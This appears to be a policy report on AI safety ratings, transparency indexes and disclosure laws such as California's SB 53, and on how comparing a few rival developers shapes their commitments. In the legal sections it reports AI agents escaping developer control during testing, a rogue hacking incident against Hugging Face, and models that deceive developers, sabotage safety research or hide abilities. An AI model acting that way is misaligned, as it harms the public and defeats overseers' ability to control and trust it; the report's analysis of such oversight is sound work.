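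Almost every company in the 2025 transparency index published capability test scores, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. This may be because customers pay for capability, so a developer would lose more by leaving out capability scores than by leaving out risk results.

### Who can put pressure on a developer

Business customers have had some effect on developers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that some developers said they took part because customers had asked about transparency. IBM also advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy, so it presumably expects openness to help sales. But other developers said they tell customers more than they tell the public, so a large customer can get its answers privately. There seems to be no comparable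 evidence that consumers have stopped using a chatbot because of a poor safety grade.

A poor reputation could also make it harder for a developer to attract and keep staff, since experienced AI researchers can choose where they work. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Nobody appears to have shown that an AI developer has lost staff because of a poor rating, but employees have changed a developer's conduct in other ways. In May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement terms after Vox reported that people who refused to sign them risked losing their equity. That scandal concerned a single practice that OpenAI could quickly drop, unlike a low grade for the whole company.

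Investors could demand a higher return from a badly rated developer, and insurers could charge it more. No public evidence was found that either has done so because of a safety or transparency score. Wan and colleagues give OpenAI 35 out of 100 while describing it as the most valuable private company in the world. The low score evidently didn't keep investors away, though they might have valued the company even more highly with a better one.

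The press can make a low rank embarrassing. In December 2025, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that companies had begun to take its safety index more seriously (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). He noted that four of the five American companies now answered its survey, and that Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy. Seven months later, the number answering was still four, but Meta had replaced xAI. Tegmark also has an interest in saying that the index works.

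Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished near the middle of Wan and colleagues' 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies may care more about avoiding last place than about reaching first. That is plausible, but the companies might also have scored similarly because they have similar businesses and legal worries.

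Legislators may be the most important audience, because they can affect even developers that ignore the ratings. According to Wan and colleagues, policymakers drew on the 2023 transparency index for the EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and for a bill in the US Congress. This is the index team's own account of its influence. The Act has also influenced the index, as the team designed its 2025 indicators on training data to match a disclosure template from the EU's AI Office. If companies score better on those indicators in the next edition, the law is more likely to be the cause than the index.

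### What ratings did in other industries

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began to issue letter grades to restaurants for hygiene. Some cities required restaurants to display the grade, while others made this optional. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie used these differences to study the effects of the grades in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspection scores rose, and customers became more responsive to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

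The finding on illness didn't hold up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before grading began. Illness then fell in neighbouring counties too, although they hadn't changed their grading. The grades may have made restaurants cleaner or inspectors more generous, but we can't conclude that they made diners healthier. Similarly, someone who sees only an AI developer's rising score could wrongly conclude that scoring had made its products safer.

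Ratings can also do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly patients there with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. After publication began, surgeons in the two states performed bypasses on healthier patients than before, relative to surgeons elsewhere. Surgeons and hospitals had apparently become more reluctant to operate on sicker patients, who had worse outcomes as a result.

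A surgeon may be tempted to turn away very ill patients because doing so lowers the expected death rate. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 1% risk of death and 10 with a 20% risk. Turning away those 10 would cut the expected death rate from 2.9% to 1% without any improvement in the surgeon's skill. The published rates did adjust for how ill patients were, but doctors know things about a patient that the adjustment misses. Similarly, an AI developer can improve its score by dropping a test on which its model looks dangerous, or by replacing a firm promise with one it can't break.

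Poor ratings sometimes lead companies to improve. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred companies when an agency that advised investors extended its environmental ratings to many new companies. Those that received poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than other companies did. The response was strongest where improvement was cheap or where regulation gave a company more to gain from it. The comparison with other companies matters because companies that do unusually badly one year often do better the next, even if nobody rates them.

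Researchers have found a similar pattern in AI, though on a much narrower problem. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests showing that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported new tests of all three companies' systems, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the first three companies had considerably reduced the gaps, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as those in the 2018 tests. If the whole industry had been improving, Amazon and Kairos should have had smaller gaps too. Five systems are a small sample, but this comparison is better evidence of a rating's effect than a rise in the average score would be.

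### Why transparency scores rose in 2024

Average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. The first two editions, about six months apart, used the same 100 indicators and standards. All eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, by 19 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. The index assessed the same AI21 model both times, so a change of product can't explain the company's gain.

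The main difference was that the team asked developers to write reports in 2024, whereas in 2023 it had searched for public information itself. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised their scores by an average of 14.2 points. Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 44, still seven points above the 2023 average. The remaining gain could have come from changes in the group of companies, or from public information that the team had missed in 2023.

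Some of the new disclosures were substantial. Writer said it had trained its model on 1,024 processors for 74 days, emitting the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI21 published its first model card for the model under review. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

Companies published this information in response to the team's questions, so the index very probably caused much of the rise. Embarrassment over a low score in 2023 doesn't seem to have been the main reason, because the six developers first scored in 2024 averaged 57.5, only about one point less than the eight scored before. In the face recognition tests, by contrast, the newcomers there were far behind. A detailed request for information may have mattered more than an earlier bad result, although the developers new to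 the index could read the 2023 edition and prepare.

Companies don't usually explain why they disclose something. In the journal version of *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conclude only that the index "likely contributes" to the improvements.

### How much of the 2025 fall was real?

The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team changed both the companies it scored and the questions. Nine companies appear in both editions, so we can separate the effect of changing the set of companies from the change in those nine companies' scores.

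| Group of companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 57.9 |
| The nine returning companies in 2024 | 55.3 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 |

The returning companies' average fell by only about six points. The other 11 points of the overall drop came from changes in which companies were scored. The five that left had averaged 63, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

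Even the six-point fall may overstate the decline in disclosure. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by five, but both companies wrote their own reports in 2024 and neither did in 2025. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell only from 56.0 to 54.1. Large gains by IBM and Writer partly offset losses at the other five, including a 29-point drop at Meta. The team had also rewritten most of the indicators, so a company could lose points while disclosing as much as before.

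Mistral's score also depended on which model the team examined. In 2024 its flagship was Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, but in 2025 it was Medium 3, which Mistral kept closed. That changed what the company offers the public, but it is different from withdrawing information about an existing model.

The best evidence that some companies became less open comes from questions they answered in 2024 but not in 2025.

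| Company | Subject | Answer in 2024 | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | None |
| OpenAI | Supplier of computing power | Microsoft Azure | None |
| OpenAI | Enforcement of its rules for users | Human reviewers and automated checks, leading to warnings, suspensions or bans | A brief statement that the model can refuse some image requests |
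| Meta | Behaviour it restricts in its model | Three categories, with examples | None |

New indicators can't explain these changes. Wan and colleagues connect them to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market, where information about a model is more valuable to rivals. If that is right, these companies expected to gain more commercially from secrecy than they would lose from a lower score. Half as many developers wrote reports in 2025 as in 2024, which suggests that taking part in the index has also become less attractive.

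Among the six companies scored in all three editions, those that started lowest improved most. Amazon rose from 12 to 39 and AI21 from 25 to 66, while Meta fell from 54 to 31 and OpenAI from 48 to 35. This resembles Chatterji and Toffel's finding about poorly rated companies. But very high and very low scores tend to move towards the middle anyway, and the index has no comparison group of similar, unrated developers.

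### Safety grades and weaker promises

Eight companies were graded in both of the latest editions of the AI Safety Index, from December 2025 and July 2026. Meta's letter grade rose, four companies' grades fell, and three stayed the same. This isn't good evidence that the industry became less safe, because the Future of Life Institute had also changed its panel and added indicators on serious incidents and military use. Either addition could lower a company's grade for conduct that earlier editions hadn't specifically covered.

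Meta's more detailed safety framework may not have been a response to its earlier grade either, since a company that expects to need a fuller framework for regulators has a reason to write one whatever its grade. The institute notes that several companies were expanding their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Google DeepMind, for example, added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers, and Wan and colleagues connect this to the EU's Code of Practice, which also lists it.

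Some frameworks also became vaguer. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and several of the changes lowered the scores.

| Company | Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testing | Outside teams will test its safeguards | Outside teams may see unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Law enforcement | Notify immediately | May notify |
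| Google DeepMind | AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration compared with "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Who makes decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They caution that a company may simplify its public policy while improving what it does internally. But outsiders can no longer hold xAI to its promise of outside testing, or check whether Google DeepMind's three councils reviewed a decision. Two raters could also reasonably disagree about Google DeepMind's revision, since it covers more risks but defines some thresholds less precisely.

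OpenAI also dropped a useful commitment. An early version of its framework included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found nothing comparable in the later version. Anthropic did explain why it removed its promise to pause unilaterally, so readers can at least judge its reasons.

SaferAI had been publishing ratings since 2024, but they didn't prevent any of the revisions. Ratings may even give companies a reason to promise less, if journalists pay more attention to a broken promise than to a vague one. SaferAI gives lower marks for wording that leaves companies discretion, but this can counter the incentive only if companies care enough about their scores.

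### Late system cards and the White House promises

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, after researchers and journalists had criticised its absence. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later, also after public criticism. The criticism may have hurried both companies, but they might have published the cards eventually without it. Google, for instance, had described its release as experimental and could argue that the full documentation would follow. People were using both models before they could read the safety results. Meta had published a technical report for Llama 2 but still had not published one for Llama 4 when Wan and colleagues finished their 2025 index.

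Google and Meta were among the companies that promised the White House in 2023 to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight such commitments, using what each had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. A low score could mean that a company had broken its promise or that it had kept it without publishing evidence. The commitments didn't require companies to show that they had complied, so outsiders often couldn't tell which.

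Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues say their index later prompted new disclosures on this subject. The claim is credible, even though Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both studies, because the index team dealt with the companies directly and could see which disclosures followed from its questions. The new disclosures don't show that the weights became harder to steal.

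## What do disclosure laws and official reporting schemes add?

Companies that broke the promises they made to the White House in 2023 risked little more than embarrassment. Since then, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require large AI developers to disclose safety information. Only California's law and the EU's rules on general-purpose models were fully in force in December 2026.

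| Law | In force | What the public sees | What developers send to officials | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Serious incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
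| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Much the same, plus information from the audit | Serious incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request; serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

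### The three state laws

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have the strictest duties. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), they must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and summarise the risks from their internal use of models for the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

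They must also publish a report before they release a new model, and a system card can serve as that report. xAI's six-week delay in publishing Grok 4's card would now probably break the law if the model was large enough.

The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter one, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California Assembly committee analysis described its successor as a "very light-touch approach". According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made developers' assessments of internal use confidential, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

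New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

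New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, so the office could ask for more detail without a new law. The law firm Davis Polk notes that this office and the state's Attorney General will share enforcement.

Illinois followed in July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, and that OpenAI supports them as the basis for a national standard. The Trump administration opposes such state laws. To prepare for federal rules, Illinois lets companies satisfy some of its requirements by complying with equivalent federal ones.

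### The European rules

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. Providers must publish a summary of their training data, adopt a copyright policy, and give technical information to businesses that build on the model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. Its provider must also assess and reduce those risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

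The EU's Code of Practice gives the companies that sign it more specific steps for meeting these duties. Signatories to its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication helps officials or others assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act but has to show compliance another way.

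The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, is much larger than any American state's. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, it would be €600 million. California would have to prove hundreds of separate violations of SB 53 to impose a similar fine.

### When a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework

Before 2026, no law specifically required developers to follow their own frameworks. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" now faces a penalty based on the severity of the violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a rating body that finds a violation can only report it.

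An early test of California's AI safety law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

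OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

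A court would have to decide what the framework required, which it could do largely from public documents. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, it would also have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. That is harder, because OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks of autonomous work.

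SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The text of the penalty for breaking a framework has no such exemption. So OpenAI could in principle owe a fine for misreading its own policy, even if its statement about compliance was honest.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026), published that autumn, describes Rob Bonta's AI work, including inquiries into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents and xAI's Grok, but doesn't mention GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders can't tell whether his office rejected the Midas Project's complaint, is still considering it, or never took it up.

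### The suit over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

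The choice of older laws affects which penalties and orders the state can seek. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). At that rate, the state would need 400 violations to match the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, although a court might count a misleading statement to many customers as many violations. The state is also asking for an order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, which may be one reason Bonta didn't rely on it alone.

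### The incentive to promise less

If a developer can be fined for breaking a promise but not for declining to make it, a vague framework is safer for the developer than a firm one. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise outside testing before every major release. It sees a 20% chance that it will want to skip the testing once, and a 50% chance that the state would then win the full $1 million fine. The expected fine for making the promise is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $100,000. If the developer writes that it "may" use outside testers, the expected fine is zero.

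A $100,000 fine alone shouldn't have much effect on a company with billions in revenue. Its lawyers may worry more about a public lawsuit, or about customers and shareholders using the broken promise in their own cases.

SB 53 limits how far a company can weaken its safety framework. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the company sets danger thresholds and what it does when a model reaches them. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. But the company decides how strict the thresholds are. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than that a developer "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Signatories to the EU's Code have less discretion because they commit to particular steps, including outside evaluation in many cases, though they too set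 their own limits on acceptable risk.

There is only weak evidence that these laws have led companies to promise less. xAI and Google DeepMind made their frameworks vaguer in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, perhaps because they anticipated the law or perhaps for other reasons. Anthropic's revised policy, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, took effect eight weeks after SB 53 did, but Anthropic explained the change mainly by what competitors might do. OpenAI's clarification about GPT-5.3-Codex fits the theory better. The company adopted the less demanding reading of its own rule and published it with the model, though it might have done the same without the law.

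Other companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The laws may therefore lead developers to cover more subjects while making fewer firm commitments on each. SaferAI's researchers already record whether a company writes "will" or "may", so they could test this by comparing changes in wording at companies that SB 53 covers with changes at companies too small for the law to cover.

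### What outsiders can collect

Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, aggregators and rating bodies can now count on a framework from every large developer the law covers and a report with every new model. In their reports, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. A separate California law, mentioned in the Act, requires developers to post documentation about their training data.

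SB 53 doesn't make developers' test results comparable, because it doesn't prescribe any benchmark, harness or file format. Two developers can comply with reports that have no score in common. Developers can also redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A collector can therefore record that something is missing, which is harder when a developer leaves out a test without saying so.

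Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined figures on incidents each year. If it reported five incidents at ten companies, readers couldn't tell whether five companies had one each or one company had all five. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar limit on Illinois's public report. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with officials, but it prevents any rating from reflecting what they report.

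Officials don't receive reports of every incident either. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of those cases probably didn't meet that definition, though some might meet another, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

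Bonta's office had to use subpoenas to ask about them. Its complaint says that OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The office says it still doesn't know the full scope of the problem (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says it has dealt with the office constructively.

The G7's Hiroshima process, a set of international principles for advanced AI, relies on voluntary reports. Organisations answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, publishes the answers. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's September 2025 synthesis, drew on reports from 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu.

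Because companies answer the same questions, their answers are easier to find than they would be in 20 different policy documents. But companies choose their own wording and level of detail, so one may describe a testing programme at length while another may say only that it tests for risk. Readers can still compare the practices that companies describe. The OECD found, for instance, that only some of the larger companies had adopted technical tools such as watermarks to identify AI-made content. Its synthesis isn't an audit of whether companies follow the practices they describe, and developers that don't take part face no penalty.

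### Audits by law and by promise

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large developers. Each developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also regulates auditors' access to information and the publication of their results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for both the audits and the duty to publish model reports.

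A compliance audit could reveal that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, which an outsider reading the framework would miss. A company with a vague framework would have fewer specific commitments to break, so audits could strengthen the incentive to promise less. Developers will also choose their own auditors, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before researchers assigned auditors at random.

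California legislators have proposed other ways to organise outside checks. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, the Attorney General would license private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer could use the certificate as a defence if sued over harm from the model. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which would help readers find out who had approved a model.

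The White House has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles on "robust internal controls". According to the Associated Press, the accord also provides for an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

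The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company can appoint a friendly auditor, or none, without breaking the law. But if it falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, a state could sue it for misleading them, much as California is now suing OpenAI over its assurances about safe testing.

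## Can comparison discipline developers when there are only a few?

Disclosure laws let developers set most of their own risk limits, so outsiders often judge each company by what its rivals do. Economists developed the theory of such comparisons for businesses such as hospitals and regional utilities, which have similar counterparts elsewhere. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and when a company has two or three close rivals, a change at one of them can alter the whole comparison.

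### Few companies, frequent changes of lead

Researchers mostly choose to test models from a few companies. The table below adds up the results that Batzner and colleagues list for the 24 most-tested systems in the Every Eval Ever database, 23 of which belong to five companies.

| Company | Entries among the top 24 | Results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 10,563 |
| Google | 4 | 2,428 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1,556 |
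| DeepSeek | 2 | 1,376 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 1,132 |
| Other (InternVL2.5-8B) | 1 | 339 |

OpenAI accounts for about 61% of these results. However, the 24 entries make up less than 8% of the database, and two of the models appear twice under different spellings. The list also includes models as old as GPT-3.5, so it can't be used to estimate anyone's current market share.

The lead in capability changes often. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI announced the finding in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) on 8 July, so these figures run to the summer of 2026.

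In some of the 17 changes, a company seems to have overtaken its own model. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models begins with o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. The record changed four times in that sequence but passed between companies only twice, from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and back.

Still, the leading companies are so close together that one that stopped improving its models would soon lose its place. In the scores that Epoch AI published with its finding on GPT-4, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, each with a margin of error of several points. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 155.1. The record has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gap of six points is roughly five months of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since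 January 2026.

This rivalry may put developers at a greater disadvantage for doing safety work. If a model typically leads for seven weeks, a developer that spends an extra seven weeks on safety tests could miss its entire time in the lead. Safety ratings also come out too slowly to keep up with changes in the lead. The last two editions of the AI Safety Index were seven months apart, long enough for the capability lead to change about four times at the median pace.

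### Judging a company by its rivals

Yardstick competition means judging or rewarding each firm by comparison with similar firms. Andrei Shleifer set out the theory in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) for regulated monopolies, such as utilities that each serve a different area. If a regulator simply covers a monopoly's costs, the monopoly has little reason to reduce them. But the regulator doesn't know how low the costs could go, so it can't easily set a target. Shleifer's solution is to base each firm's price on the average cost of the others:

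price for firm *i* = (sum of the other firms' costs) ÷ (*N* − 1)

Here *N* is the number of firms. Suppose three firms have costs of 8, 10 and 12 per unit. Their prices are then 11, 10 and 9, so the least efficient firm loses 3 on every unit it sells. If it cuts its cost to 9, its price stays at 9, because its own cost isn't in the formula, and the loss disappears. The other two firms' prices fall to 9.5 and 8.5, which puts pressure on them to cut costs too.

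Shleifer showed that identical firms acting independently would all choose the efficient level of cost. The regulator must also contribute to each firm's spending on cutting costs, again based on the other firms' average, and must be willing to let an inefficient firm fail.

AI ratings lack the payment that this scheme depends on. A rating body can publish a comparison, but any reward or penalty has to come from customers, employees, investors or governments. Shleifer's monopolies also don't compete for customers, so none of them loses business by spending money on an improvement. An AI developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to the companies it is compared with.

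In Shleifer's model, even two firms would be enough for comparison to work. In practice, having few firms is a problem because each has a large influence on the standard for its rivals. When a rater compares each of *N* firms with the average of the others, each of those others supplies 1 ÷ (*N* − 1) of that average.

| Firms | One firm's share of a rival's yardstick | Effect on that yardstick if the firm's score falls by 10 points |
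|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | −10 |
| 3 | 50% | −5 |
| 9 | 12.5% | −1.25 |
| 20 | 5.3% | −0.5 |

When there are only a few developers, a change in one rival's score can move a developer above its rivals' average. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, OpenAI scored 2.28, slightly below the 2.34 average of its two closest rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If Google DeepMind had scored 0.4 lower, that average would have been 2.14, and OpenAI would have been above it without changing anything.

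Comparing OpenAI with all eight other companies in the index would greatly reduce Google DeepMind's influence on the average. But those eight averaged only 1.15, so OpenAI would appear to be doing about twice as well as its peers. Adding companies makes the average harder for any one company to shift, but also easier to beat, because many of the companies available to add have weak safety records.

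Random error is a smaller problem. If all the scores have independent errors of the same size, the error in the gap between one company's score and its rivals' average is only about a fifth larger with three companies than with twenty.

Comparing companies with one another cancels out changes that affect them all equally. This helps when a rater makes its test harder and every score falls by ten points, because the gaps between companies stay the same. But the gaps also stay the same if every company becomes ten points less safe. A grade based only on relative positions could have missed the change when four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause.

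### Fixed standards and the peer ceiling

A fixed standard makes a shared decline visible. Suppose three companies' scores all fall from 60 to 40. Each company still matches the average of the other two, but it is now 30 points below a fixed standard of 70 instead of 10. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue for asking companies to state the maximum risk they will accept, because outsiders can then see when a company relaxes its limit. They found that several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

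A rater may set a fixed standard unrealistically high. SaferAI's peer ceiling partly avoids this problem, since at least one company has already made each commitment in it. The ceiling also gives the top-ranked company something to aim for, because Anthropic came first but scored 20 points below it.

A single company can usually lower an average more than it can lower the ceiling. If two companies share the top score on a criterion, one of them can weaken its policy without lowering the ceiling. But some parts of the ceiling depend on one company. Anthropic scored 75% for describing an executive in charge of risk, while the next best companies, G42, Cohere and Microsoft, each scored 25%. If Anthropic dropped that part of its policy, the ceiling on this criterion would fall by 50 points.

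A rater could prevent this by keeping the highest score any company has ever achieved as the benchmark, even if every company later abandoned the practice that earned it. Companies could fairly ask for an exception if the practice had proved unworkable, but they would have to explain why.

### Five large developers in the middle

The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 transparency index took five of the six places from fourth to ninth. DeepSeek took the other, between OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft is also a member, but it declined to take part. If the 13 companies were ranked at random, any given five would fall within six neighbouring places only about 3% of the time. The cluster probably has a cause, although anyone who checks enough groups of companies will eventually find one that clusters by chance.

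If large developers mainly want to avoid last place, as Wan and colleagues suggest, comparison might push the worst performers to improve without encouraging anyone to lead. Consistent with this, the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the five companies fell from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
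| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |

We would expect this if companies cared mainly about staying near their rivals, since a company far ahead could then disclose less with little harm to itself. But the range could also have narrowed because extreme scores usually drift towards the middle, and because of the new indicators in 2025.

A rival explanation is that the five companies have similar reasons to disclose some things and withhold others. They disclosed considerably less than the other eight companies about how they build their models, and slightly more about what happens after release. Large developers have valuable technical secrets to protect, and they have the staff to write detailed privacy policies and rules for users. A company that wanted only a respectable total score would have no particular reason to earn its points in this pattern.

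The companies' results on individual indicators also support this explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70, so its similar total came from a rather different set of disclosures. Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which belongs to the Forum, matched on 88. Anthropic didn't submit a report in 2025, which would be odd for a company trying to secure a particular place.

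Similar costs therefore seem the better explanation, though the companies could also be watching one another. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures, but they note that it may coordinate how members meet voluntary commitments to governments.

### Does more competition mean more disclosure?

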